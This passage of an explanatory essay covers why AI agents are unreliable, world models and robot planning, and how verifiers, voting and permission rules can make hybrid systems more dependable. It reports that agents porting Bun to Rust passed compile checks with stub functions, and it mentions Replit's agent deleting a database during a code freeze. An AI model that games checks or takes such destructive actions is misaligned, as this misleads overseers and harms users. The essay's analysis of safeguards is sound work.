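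One example was Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices and collected empty soda cans from desks. The parts of its control system exchanged no messages. The can finder turned the robot towards a can, the arm started moving when the wheels stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert had no plan, so it couldn't act on an outdated one. If a person put a can in its hand, Herbert took it.

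Brooks also argued from evolution that sensing and moving must be the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, but expert knowledge only in the last few hundred years. Language models have since acquired expert knowledge without sensing and moving, though they still can't reliably insert a plug. That suggests sensing and moving are harder, as Brooks argued, but don't have to come first. He accepted that evidence would have to decide whether intelligence needs a body.

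Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) that an agent trained to copy experts sees only the experts' actions. If it learns to book flights from successful bookings, it never sees what happens after someone enters an invalid date, so it may not know how to recover the first time it makes that mistake.

Getting from these arguments to "unreliable agents need bodies" takes several steps:

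1. Agents act unreliably. This is well established.
2. The main reason is that they can't keep track of their environment or predict what their actions will change. This is only partly true. Stale or lost information probably causes many failures on long computer tasks, but it doesn't explain the Replit deletion.
3. Training on text can't fix this. This needs evidence.
4. Acting in the physical world can fix it, and acting in software can't. This needs evidence too.
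5. The agent will then be more consistent, robust, predictable and safe, as well as more successful on average. This needs separate evidence.

### LeCun's design

Frequent sensing helps a robot that can try again, but not an agent that is about to delete a database, because the agent would see the result only after the deletion. To avoid an irreversible mistake, an agent has to predict it before acting.

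Prediction is central to the design that Yann LeCun proposed while at Meta. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, asks how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and how they could learn to reason and plan. In slides for a talk that year, LeCun (2022) divides the system into six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts future states.
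- The cost module scores how bad a state is, which LeCun calls "discomfort".
- The actor searches for the best sequence of actions.
- Short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

The system can act in two ways. In the fast mode, it goes straight from the current state to an action, much as a vision-language-action model (VLA) does. In the slow mode, it plans. An encoder turns the observation *x* into an abstract state, and a predictor computes what each action would do to that state:

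*s*₀ = Enc(*x*)

*s*ₜ₊₁ = Pred(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

In the simplest version, the actor then looks for the actions *a*₀, …, *a*ₙ₋₁ that give the predicted end state the lowest cost, *C*(*s*ₙ).

The states are lists of numbers, not pictures. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) explain why in *V-JEPA 2*, using a field of grass as an example. A model that predicts pixels has to predict the exact place of every blade, which is impossible and doesn't matter for most tasks. Predicting abstract states lets a model leave out the grass and predict where a moving object will go.

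### How V-JEPA 2 plans

V-JEPA 2 is Meta's most direct test of this idea on robots, and LeCun is one of its developers. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of video. During training, the software hid parts of each clip, and a predictor had to work out the encoder's representation of the hidden parts from the visible ones. The objective was to minimize

‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁

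Here *x* is the clip with parts hidden, *y* is the full clip, Δ marks the hidden places, and the bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. *Ē* is a slowly updated copy of the encoder *E*. Without the copy, the encoder could reach a perfect score by giving every video the same useless representation.

This first stage involved no actions. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. Each action consists of seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The cost of a plan is the distance between the predicted end state and a picture of the goal:

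cost = ‖*P*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ; *s*, *z*) − *z*goal‖₁

where *s* is the gripper's current position, *z* is the encoded camera image and *z*goal is the encoded picture of the goal. One planning cycle goes like this:

1. The encoder converts the camera image and the goal picture into abstract states.
2. The software draws 800 candidate actions at random.
3. The predictor computes the state each candidate would lead to, and the software works out its cost.
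4. The software keeps the best candidates, draws 800 new ones close to them and repeats this for ten rounds.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, which moves the gripper at most about 13 centimetres.
6. The camera takes a new image, and the cycle starts again.

Replanning after each action stops errors from building up. Suppose a robot's gripper is 30 centimetres from a cup and can move 10 centimetres per action, but the motors cover only 80% of the distance the model predicts. A robot that carries out a three-action plan without looking stops after 24 centimetres. A robot that replans after every action has also moved 24 centimetres by then, but it detects the remaining gap and continues, reaching 28.8 centimetres after the fourth action and 29.8 after the fifth. In effect, it combines LeCun's predictions with Brooks's advice to keep looking.

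### The robot trials

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two labs that had supplied none of the training data. They compared it with Octo, an older VLA that learned by imitation. Each figure is the average of ten trials in each lab.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
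| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

This is a big improvement on Octo, but 16 successes in 20 trials could come from a true success rate between about 56% and 94%. Oddly, the robot grasped the box in only 25% of the grasping trials, yet it succeeded in 65% of the trials where it had to both grasp and place the box. Part of the reason may be that people gave it more help on the longer task by supplying pictures of two intermediate stages. The software switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps.

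In the second lab, the plans were only one action long, so people had done most of the long-range planning when they chose the pictures. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that predictions get worse the further ahead the model looks, and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

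The trials support LeCun's preference for abstract states. When the same lab planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video, each action took four minutes to compute instead of 16 seconds. Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place tasks. The search covered only 80 candidates per round, which may explain some of the failures, but searching 800 would have taken far longer.

The trials are weaker evidence that having a body would make agents more reliable, because V-JEPA 2 learned mostly by watching. It trained on at least 16,000 times as much ordinary video as robot video.

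LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now pursues the idea at a start-up, AMI Labs. The company has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. AMI Labs doesn't appear to have published any robot results. In September its vice-president for world models said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

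### Do world models help other robots?

The best evidence comes from Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* They built one VLA without a world model and four versions that also learned to predict abstract representations of future images. One version used prediction only for training. The other three also gave some information about the predicted future to the part that chooses movements.

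| Test | Success without a world model | Success with one (four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Short two-armed tasks, simulated | 53% | 59–62% |
| Long two-armed tasks, simulated | 31% | 47–57% |
| Moving objects, simulated | 11% | 12–16% |
| Four tasks on a real robot | 45% | 56–74% |

The gains were largest on long tasks, where looking ahead should matter most. They mostly disappeared when Ma and colleagues started from π0.5, a model that already had extensive robot training. On the simulated two-armed tasks, two versions gained between two and three percentage points, one lost half a point and one lost more than five.

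World models made the robots more capable, but their performance still dropped by about as much when conditions changed. The Princeton robustness score, which compares success with and without a disturbance, can be used to measure this in robots too. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters tabletop scenes, the score was 0.74 without a world model and 0.75 to 0.78 with one. On the two-armed tasks, when the test scenes were more varied than the training scenes, it was 0.24 without a world model and 0.19 to 0.24 with one. For π0.5, it was 0.67 without a world model and 0.64 to 0.70 with one.

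Results are similar for world action models, which predict future video and movements together. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points better than π0.5, without the large-scale robot training that several of its competitors had. But *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports 78.3% for a different world action model, well below π0.5's 85.7%. So a world model can make up for some missing robot training, but it doesn't guarantee robustness. Even *ΔWAM* doesn't fully solve the problem of a moved camera.

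Ma and colleagues' results partly support LeCun's argument for abstract states. Representations of what is in a picture helped in all four versions, while those closer to pixels did less well in altered scenes. But the representations from V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2, gave the largest gain on altered scenes in one version and made another perform worse than it did with no world model.

None of these figures measures consistency, but Ma and colleagues' setup could be used to test it directly by running each version ten times from the same starting position.

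### Learning from consequences

*Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) tests whether seeing the results of mistakes helps. The researchers took a robot model that already predicted video and trained it further on its own attempts at two tasks. It learned to copy only the successful actions. Its success rate rose when it also learned to predict the results of those actions, and rose again when it learned to predict the results of failed ones too.

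| What the model learned from | Watering a plant | Folding glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Successful actions only | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| Also the results of successful actions | 88.7% | 74.0% |
| Also the results of failed actions | 90.7% | 77.3% |

The gains are small, but they are what we would expect if the argument about causes is right. The robot never copied the failed actions, so the gains must have come from seeing what those actions led to.

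Software agents can learn from consequences too. Zhang and colleagues started with expert demonstrations of tasks such as online shopping and customer service. At each step, the language model proposed alternatives to the expert's action, and the software carried them out and recorded the results. The model learned first to predict those results, such as the error message after an invalid date, and then to copy the expert.

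This training beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks for all three small models in the main tests. One model's success rate rose from 35.9% to 40.8% on τ-bench, the customer-service test, and from 47.3% to 58.6% in a simulated online shop. Learning from the real consequences of actions seems to have mattered more than extra reasoning. When the researchers instead trained the model on its own explanations of the expert's actions, without showing it alternatives or their results, its score in the shop fell to 25.0%.

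There is also some evidence of greater robustness. Zhang and colleagues tested the three models on unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text. The largest model kept 91% of its normal success rate, compared with 79% after imitation alone. But that share rose only from 82% to 85% for the middle-sized model, and it fell from 95% to 92% for the smallest. These results are also averages, so they don't show whether an agent would succeed twice at the same task.

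Training a model to predict its observations can make it worse at acting. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) trained a very small language model to predict what it would observe next and then, without any imitation training, rewarded it for success. The model completed only 13.2% of ALFWorld tasks, fewer than a model that had skipped the prediction stage. Training it to predict only what mattered for its decisions avoided this drop.

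These experiments undermine the claim that an agent needs a body to learn what its actions do. An agent can also learn something about cause and effect from a website's error message. GPT-6 Astra even learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 through text alone once its software let it keep a fuller record.

### Practising in generated worlds

An agent can also train inside a world model, where it can make thousands of mistakes without breaking anything. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in 2025, generates a scene from a text description and updates it as a person or agent moves through it. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a newer model that can reconstruct a real place from a few images, produce up to a minute of video and help developers build simulations for robots.

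Practice in a generated world should be judged by how the agent performs after leaving it, not by how realistic the world looks. *From Word to World* (2025) used language models to simulate text environments and concluded that they reduce the amount of real interaction a language agent needs. Physical robots are a harder case because if friction or weight is slightly wrong in the generated world, the robot can learn a grasp that works only there.

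Searching for the best plan makes such errors worse. Suppose a planner compares 800 actions that all have a true cost of 10, and the model's predictions are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost will be about 6.8. The planner picks that action because the model underestimated its cost the most, and a wider search would find an even larger underestimate. Replanning limits the damage if the robot can correct its course, but not if the first action breaks something.

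### Good predictions, bad decisions

Even perfect predictions don't guarantee better decisions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models an exact copy of their environment that accurately predicted the result of any action they tried out first. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes to marked squares.

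Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. The two GPT-5 models gained one or two points on average, although GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on the lake. Agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress. When Qian and colleagues forced them to simulate before every action, they did even worse.

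These models are old, and better ones may use a simulator more sensibly. Developers can also stop leaving the model to decide whether to use one. *World Action Planner* (2026) builds simulation and search into a fixed procedure, and reports gains over the same planner without them.

The system also needs the right cost function, which a world model can't supply. V-JEPA 2's cost function measures how far the predicted outcome is from a picture of the goal, which works for putting a cup on a plate. But it ignores what happens on the way, and a picture can't express an instruction like "clean up my inbox, but ask me first". Even if Replit's agent had predicted perfectly that its command would wipe the database, it would still have needed a cost function that made breaking the code freeze worse than leaving the problem alone.

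Supporters of world models can reasonably answer that agents without one also need goals, and that a system that scores predicted outcomes at least gives its developers a place to state that deleting customer data is unacceptable. The system can then reject a command that it predicts would delete the data before running it, which matters most when nobody can undo the result. Supporters of giving agents bodies can add that text-trained models still do worst at tasks where touch and timing matter. A written description of a plug, for example, doesn't include how it feels when the plug catches on the edge of the socket.

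Sceptics can accept all of this for robots but deny that it applies to an agent that issues refunds. Such an agent needs to know what the refund tool will do to the customer's account, which it can learn from the tool.

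## Can planners, checkers and fixed rules make up for an unreliable model?

A refund tool can refuse any refund larger than the original order, whatever the model requests. A hybrid system with components like this can be more reliable than the model alone if they catch or block enough of its mistakes. Developers can check the model's proposals, compare several of its answers, restrict what it can do, or have it translate a problem for a program that solves it.

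### Translating a problem for a planner

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, had GPT-4 describe planning problems instead of solving them. It wrote the descriptions in PDDL, a formal language that standard planners can read. A PDDL problem has two files. One contains the rules of the domain, such as when a robot hand may lift a block. The other contains the objects, the starting position and the goal. The procedure has five steps:

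1. A human expert writes the rules file, once for each domain.
2. The prompt gives the model a worked example, with one problem in both English and PDDL.
3. The model writes the problem file for a new problem.
4. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
5. The model translates the plan back into English.

In one problem, five blocks started in a single stack. When GPT-4 planned by itself, its fourth step put block 2 on block 5, which already had block 3 on top. When it wrote a PDDL file without a worked example, it made up a term for the empty hand and didn't state that block 1 was on the table. With the example, it wrote a usable file, and the planner found a 12-action solution.

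Liu and colleagues tested 20 problems in each of seven domains. GPT-4 had a worked example in both columns.

| Domain | Solved by GPT-4 alone | Solved with a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
| Changing tires | 15% | 90% |
| Building towers | 0% | 20% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |

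Most of the remaining failures came from bad problem files. On the painting problems, for example, GPT-4 left out connections between tiles, which made the problem unsolvable.

A mistake like that is easy to notice because the planner returns no plan. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists other errors that a planner exposes, such as undeclared objects and misused terms. A wrong goal is more dangerous. If the user wants the red block on the blue one but the file has them the other way round, the planner will return a valid plan for putting the blue block on the red one.

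*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that on the Planetarium benchmark, over 96% of models' PDDL translations had valid syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. Results depend a lot on the task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) found that current models usually translated test goals for video games correctly, though they still made subtle errors. One safeguard is to produce two translations and have a program search for a situation in which they disagree, but the program will miss any misunderstanding that both share. The survey calls the problem circular because proving that a translation is right requires another formal version already known to be right.

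The best language models now plan about as well as standard planners, so adding a planner raises the success rate less than it did in 2023. But a planner still guarantees that its plan solves the problem described in its input file, which a language model alone can't do.

### Proposing and checking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, consider translation too small a role for a language model. Many real problems don't fit into a planner's formal language, but a model can still suggest a plan for them. In their design, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes whole plans and separate programs check them:

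1. The user describes the problem, and the model helps fill in missing details.
2. The model proposes a plan.
3. Software, often with the model's help, converts the plan into the format each checker needs.
4. Each checker tests a requirement, such as whether every action is possible or whether a trip stays within budget.
5. If the plan fails a required check, a controller collects the objections and sends them to the model, which proposes another plan.
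6. The loop ends when a plan passes every required check or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a plan that breaks its requirement. If sound verifiers cover every requirement, the system can't return a bad plan, however unreliable the model is. It can still return no plan at all if the model never proposes a good one. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested this design in four scheduling domains and reported large gains with several models.

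GPT-4 solved only about a third of Blocksworld problems in one attempt, but in earlier tests, up to 15 rounds of feedback raised the success rate to 82%. If every attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 99.8% of the problems, so the model must have been stuck on some even with feedback. When misleading words replaced the usual names, the feedback loop solved only about 10%. The verifier kept rejecting bad plans, but the model rarely proposed a good one. On a travel-planning benchmark with GPT-3.5, the loop scored only about 4%, which was six times the best score from earlier methods, 0.7%.

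Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that a language model can't check its own work. When GPT-4 criticized its own solutions to a puzzle similar to map coloring, it did worse than when it answered once, because it passed over correct solutions and ended with wrong ones. That result and the claim in their title that these models can't plan are both old, but their point about soundness doesn't depend on how good the model is.

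Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and its checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. About 31% of the answers the checker accepts will be wrong. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't lower that share. The automated judge of freelance projects had the same problem.

### Porting Bun to Rust

Programmers already have good checkers in their compilers and tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how an agent working with such checkers ported Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 worked on the port at once. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the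 code well would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner had an interest in presenting the port as a success.

The job was unusually easy to check. The old program already defined the correct behavior, and its tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on either version. Sumner used several kinds of checks:

- One copy of the model translated each file, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning.
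- After the translation, Sumner split the program into about 100 packages, and the compiler reported roughly 16,000 errors. The agents used these as a list of things to fix.
- In the first full test run, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 did. Sumner merged the port only when every test passed on all six platforms. On Linux, that meant more than 60,000 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks.

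The agents sometimes satisfied the checks in ways Sumner hadn't intended. When the goal was to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but don't do the work. They also added long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging, Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped.

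The tests still missed some bugs. The port introduced 19 known regressions, features that had worked before and no longer did, and the team has since fixed them all. In one case, the Zig code did some necessary work inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether an assumption holds. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds. Debug builds worked, but release builds skipped the work, and some web projects no longer updated properly during development. In another case, a leftover placeholder cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

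The Rust compiler gives a stronger guarantee about a narrower set of errors. It rejects ordinary Rust code that uses memory after releasing it or releases it twice, two errors that caused many of Bun's old crashes. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can use operations that the compiler can't check. A program with no memory errors can still print the wrong word, as Bun did when it displayed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

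Use outside the team is further evidence that the port works. Prisma, a software company, ran a script that had exposed a memory leak in the old version. That version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. Willison found the Rust version inside an ordinary copy of Claude Code in July, and Bun (2026) released it as a stable version in August. The team also tested the parts of Bun that read code and data files by feeding them automatically generated inputs. By July, 100 billion of these trials had led to about 15 more proposed fixes.

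### Proofs checked in Lean

Mathematics has an even stricter kind of checker. People or AI systems can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The outcome of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident they were.

Checking proofs with Lean makes even an unreliable model useful. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and Lean will identify it. Failed attempts waste computing time but do no other damage. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is therefore a fair measure for this work.

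Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not mean what its author intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes are two apart. Somebody might formalize it as "for every number *N*, there are two different primes *p* and *q* above *N* with (*p* − *q*)² ≤ 4". In ordinary arithmetic, this would be a correct formalization. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0. If *p* is the smaller prime, (*p* − *q*)² is therefore also 0, so any two different primes above *N* satisfy the condition. Lean would accept a short, valid proof of this statement, but that proof wouldn't prove the twin prime conjecture.

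A mathematician therefore still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. They should also check the axioms the proof relies on, which Lean can list, because an author can add an axiom that assumes the result.

Most paid work has no such checker. A program that checked the tax advice about Anna's condo would have caught the missing deadline only if somebody had thought to make it look for one. Developers can often check some parts of a job, such as whether an invoice adds up, but not others, such as whether the advice is good. LLM-Modulo lets a language model judge matters such as style, but Kambhampati and colleagues don't claim any guarantee for those judgements.

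### Voting on each step

If no program can check an answer, a developer can ask the model several times and compare its answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with a system called MAKER. MAKER had to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1).

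MAKER called the model separately for each vote on each move. The model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The software threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often indicated faulty reasoning. It kept collecting answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and, in the worst case, the same wrong answer every other time. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by *k*. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by *k*. The original sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the reversed one. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so the right answer wins with probability

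1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

For a model that is right 90% of the time, the results over 1,000 steps are:

| Required lead | Success per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | practically 0% | 1 |
| 3 | 99.86% | 25% | 3.7 |
| 6 | 99.9998% | 99.8% | 7.5 |

Doubling the number of votes raises the chance of a perfect run from 25% to 99.8%. The required lead grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that made roughly one mistake in 1,000 short answers. At that rate, a lead of two would give about a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of three about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues chose three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

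This is good evidence that a system can carry out a long task more reliably than its model could alone. But the puzzle suits the method very well, because the researchers supplied the strategy, every step had one right answer, and the software could tell immediately whether two answers matched. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle, and that they were testing whether models could follow a plan, not devise one.

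### When the votes aren't independent

The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every step. Suppose instead that a model is right 90% of the time on 999 steps but only 40% of the time on the last one, where it usually gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.95%. But with a required lead of six votes, the right answer wins the last step only 8% of the time, so the chance of a perfect run falls from 99.8% to 8%. Requiring a larger lead lowers the chance of getting that step right, which would be 23% with a lead of three.

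*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as a developer collects more answers from one model, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of this limit even in their puzzle, where a few steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Throwing away long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

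Using different models doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the ones that got it right.

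If every pair of votes has a correlation of ρ, *N* votes are worth about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, 100 votes are worth fewer than five. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the same mathematics to explain why adding more agents eventually stops helping.

Developers can make models' errors less correlated by choosing models that differ from each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared varied groups of models with equally capable but less varied groups, and found that the varied groups produced fewer wrong majority votes on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. However, the varied groups also gave slightly fewer correct answers on that test, because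 they failed to reach a majority more often.

Voting among copies of a model cannot restore information missing from the text they all read. If OpenClaw's scaffold had removed the instruction to wait, ten copies of the model would all have lacked it.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Permission rules can reduce the damage from a mistake without detecting it. When the model requests a tool, software outside the model compares the request with the rules. It then runs the tool, refuses or holds the request until a person approves it. A shop might use rules like these for a customer-service agent:

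| Rule | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds go only to the card that paid | Sending money to a stranger | Refunding an order that doesn't qualify |
| Refunds stop at $2,000 a day | Larger losses | Losing up to $2,000 every day |
| Deleted records stay recoverable for 30 days | Immediate permanent loss | Nobody notices until day 31 |
| Address changes need a person's approval | Changes nobody has seen | The person approves a wrong one |

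Fixed rules work no matter what caused the mistake. A prepaid card with $15 on it would have stopped Operator from spending $31.43 on eggs. In the simulated task of consulting a programming forum, a read-only account would have prevented the agent from posting sensitive code.

A rule has to cover every route to the result it is meant to prevent. Blocking the "delete" command does little if the agent can write a program that overwrites the same files. It is safer to withhold write access, as Replit now does by giving its agent a read-only copy of live data. A $100 limit per refund has a similar gap, because an agent could still issue 1,000 wrong refunds and lose $100,000. The agent must also be unable to edit the rules.

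The Bun port ran into this problem. Some of Bun's tests start thousands of processes or write gigabytes of data, and Sumner decided that the machine needed stronger isolation than a polite request could provide. The operating system enforced limits on memory and processor use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Rules also block some correct actions. If a shop never allows a refund larger than the order, its agent can't fully repay a customer who was charged twice. A person can approve such exceptions, but this works only if they read the requests. Experienced users of Claude Code often turn on full automatic approval, so a shop would do better to require approval only for a few expensive or irreversible actions.

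### Are today's agents already hybrids?

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that making neural networks bigger won't be enough, because large models still have trouble reasoning reliably with symbols. They think neurosymbolic systems are the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, particularly where people need to understand and trust the result.

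Scientific American quotes two critics of neurosymbolic approaches. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thinks that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His "bitter lesson" is that general methods that take advantage of more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

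The planning tests support Sutton's view, since the best language models caught up with specialized planners without being connected to one. LeCun's objection is strongest against building rules into the network. Training usually improves a network through many small adjustments, and a rule that only returns yes or no doesn't show which ones would help. A spending limit outside the network needs no training, so it avoids this problem.

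Another reply to the neurosymbolic case is that the systems it calls for already exist. Today's agents search databases, write and run programs, and use the results. Marcus agrees in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, where he calls Claude Code "plainly neurosymbolic", although he considers its symbolic part "a mess". He takes its success as evidence that adding some symbolic AI can achieve much more than scaling alone. That is hard to establish from Claude Code, because its model and its software both kept improving. The term "neurosymbolic" also becomes less informative if it covers every chatbot that can use a calculator.

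It matters more who writes the symbolic part and whether the model can change it. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own program to check its predictions in ARC-AGI-3, which gave it some of the benefits of symbolic AI without the hand-built knowledge that Sutton objects to. Better models will probably write more of these tools. But the model shouldn't be able to change a refund limit, because the shop wants the limit to hold even when the model's reasoning favors a larger refund.
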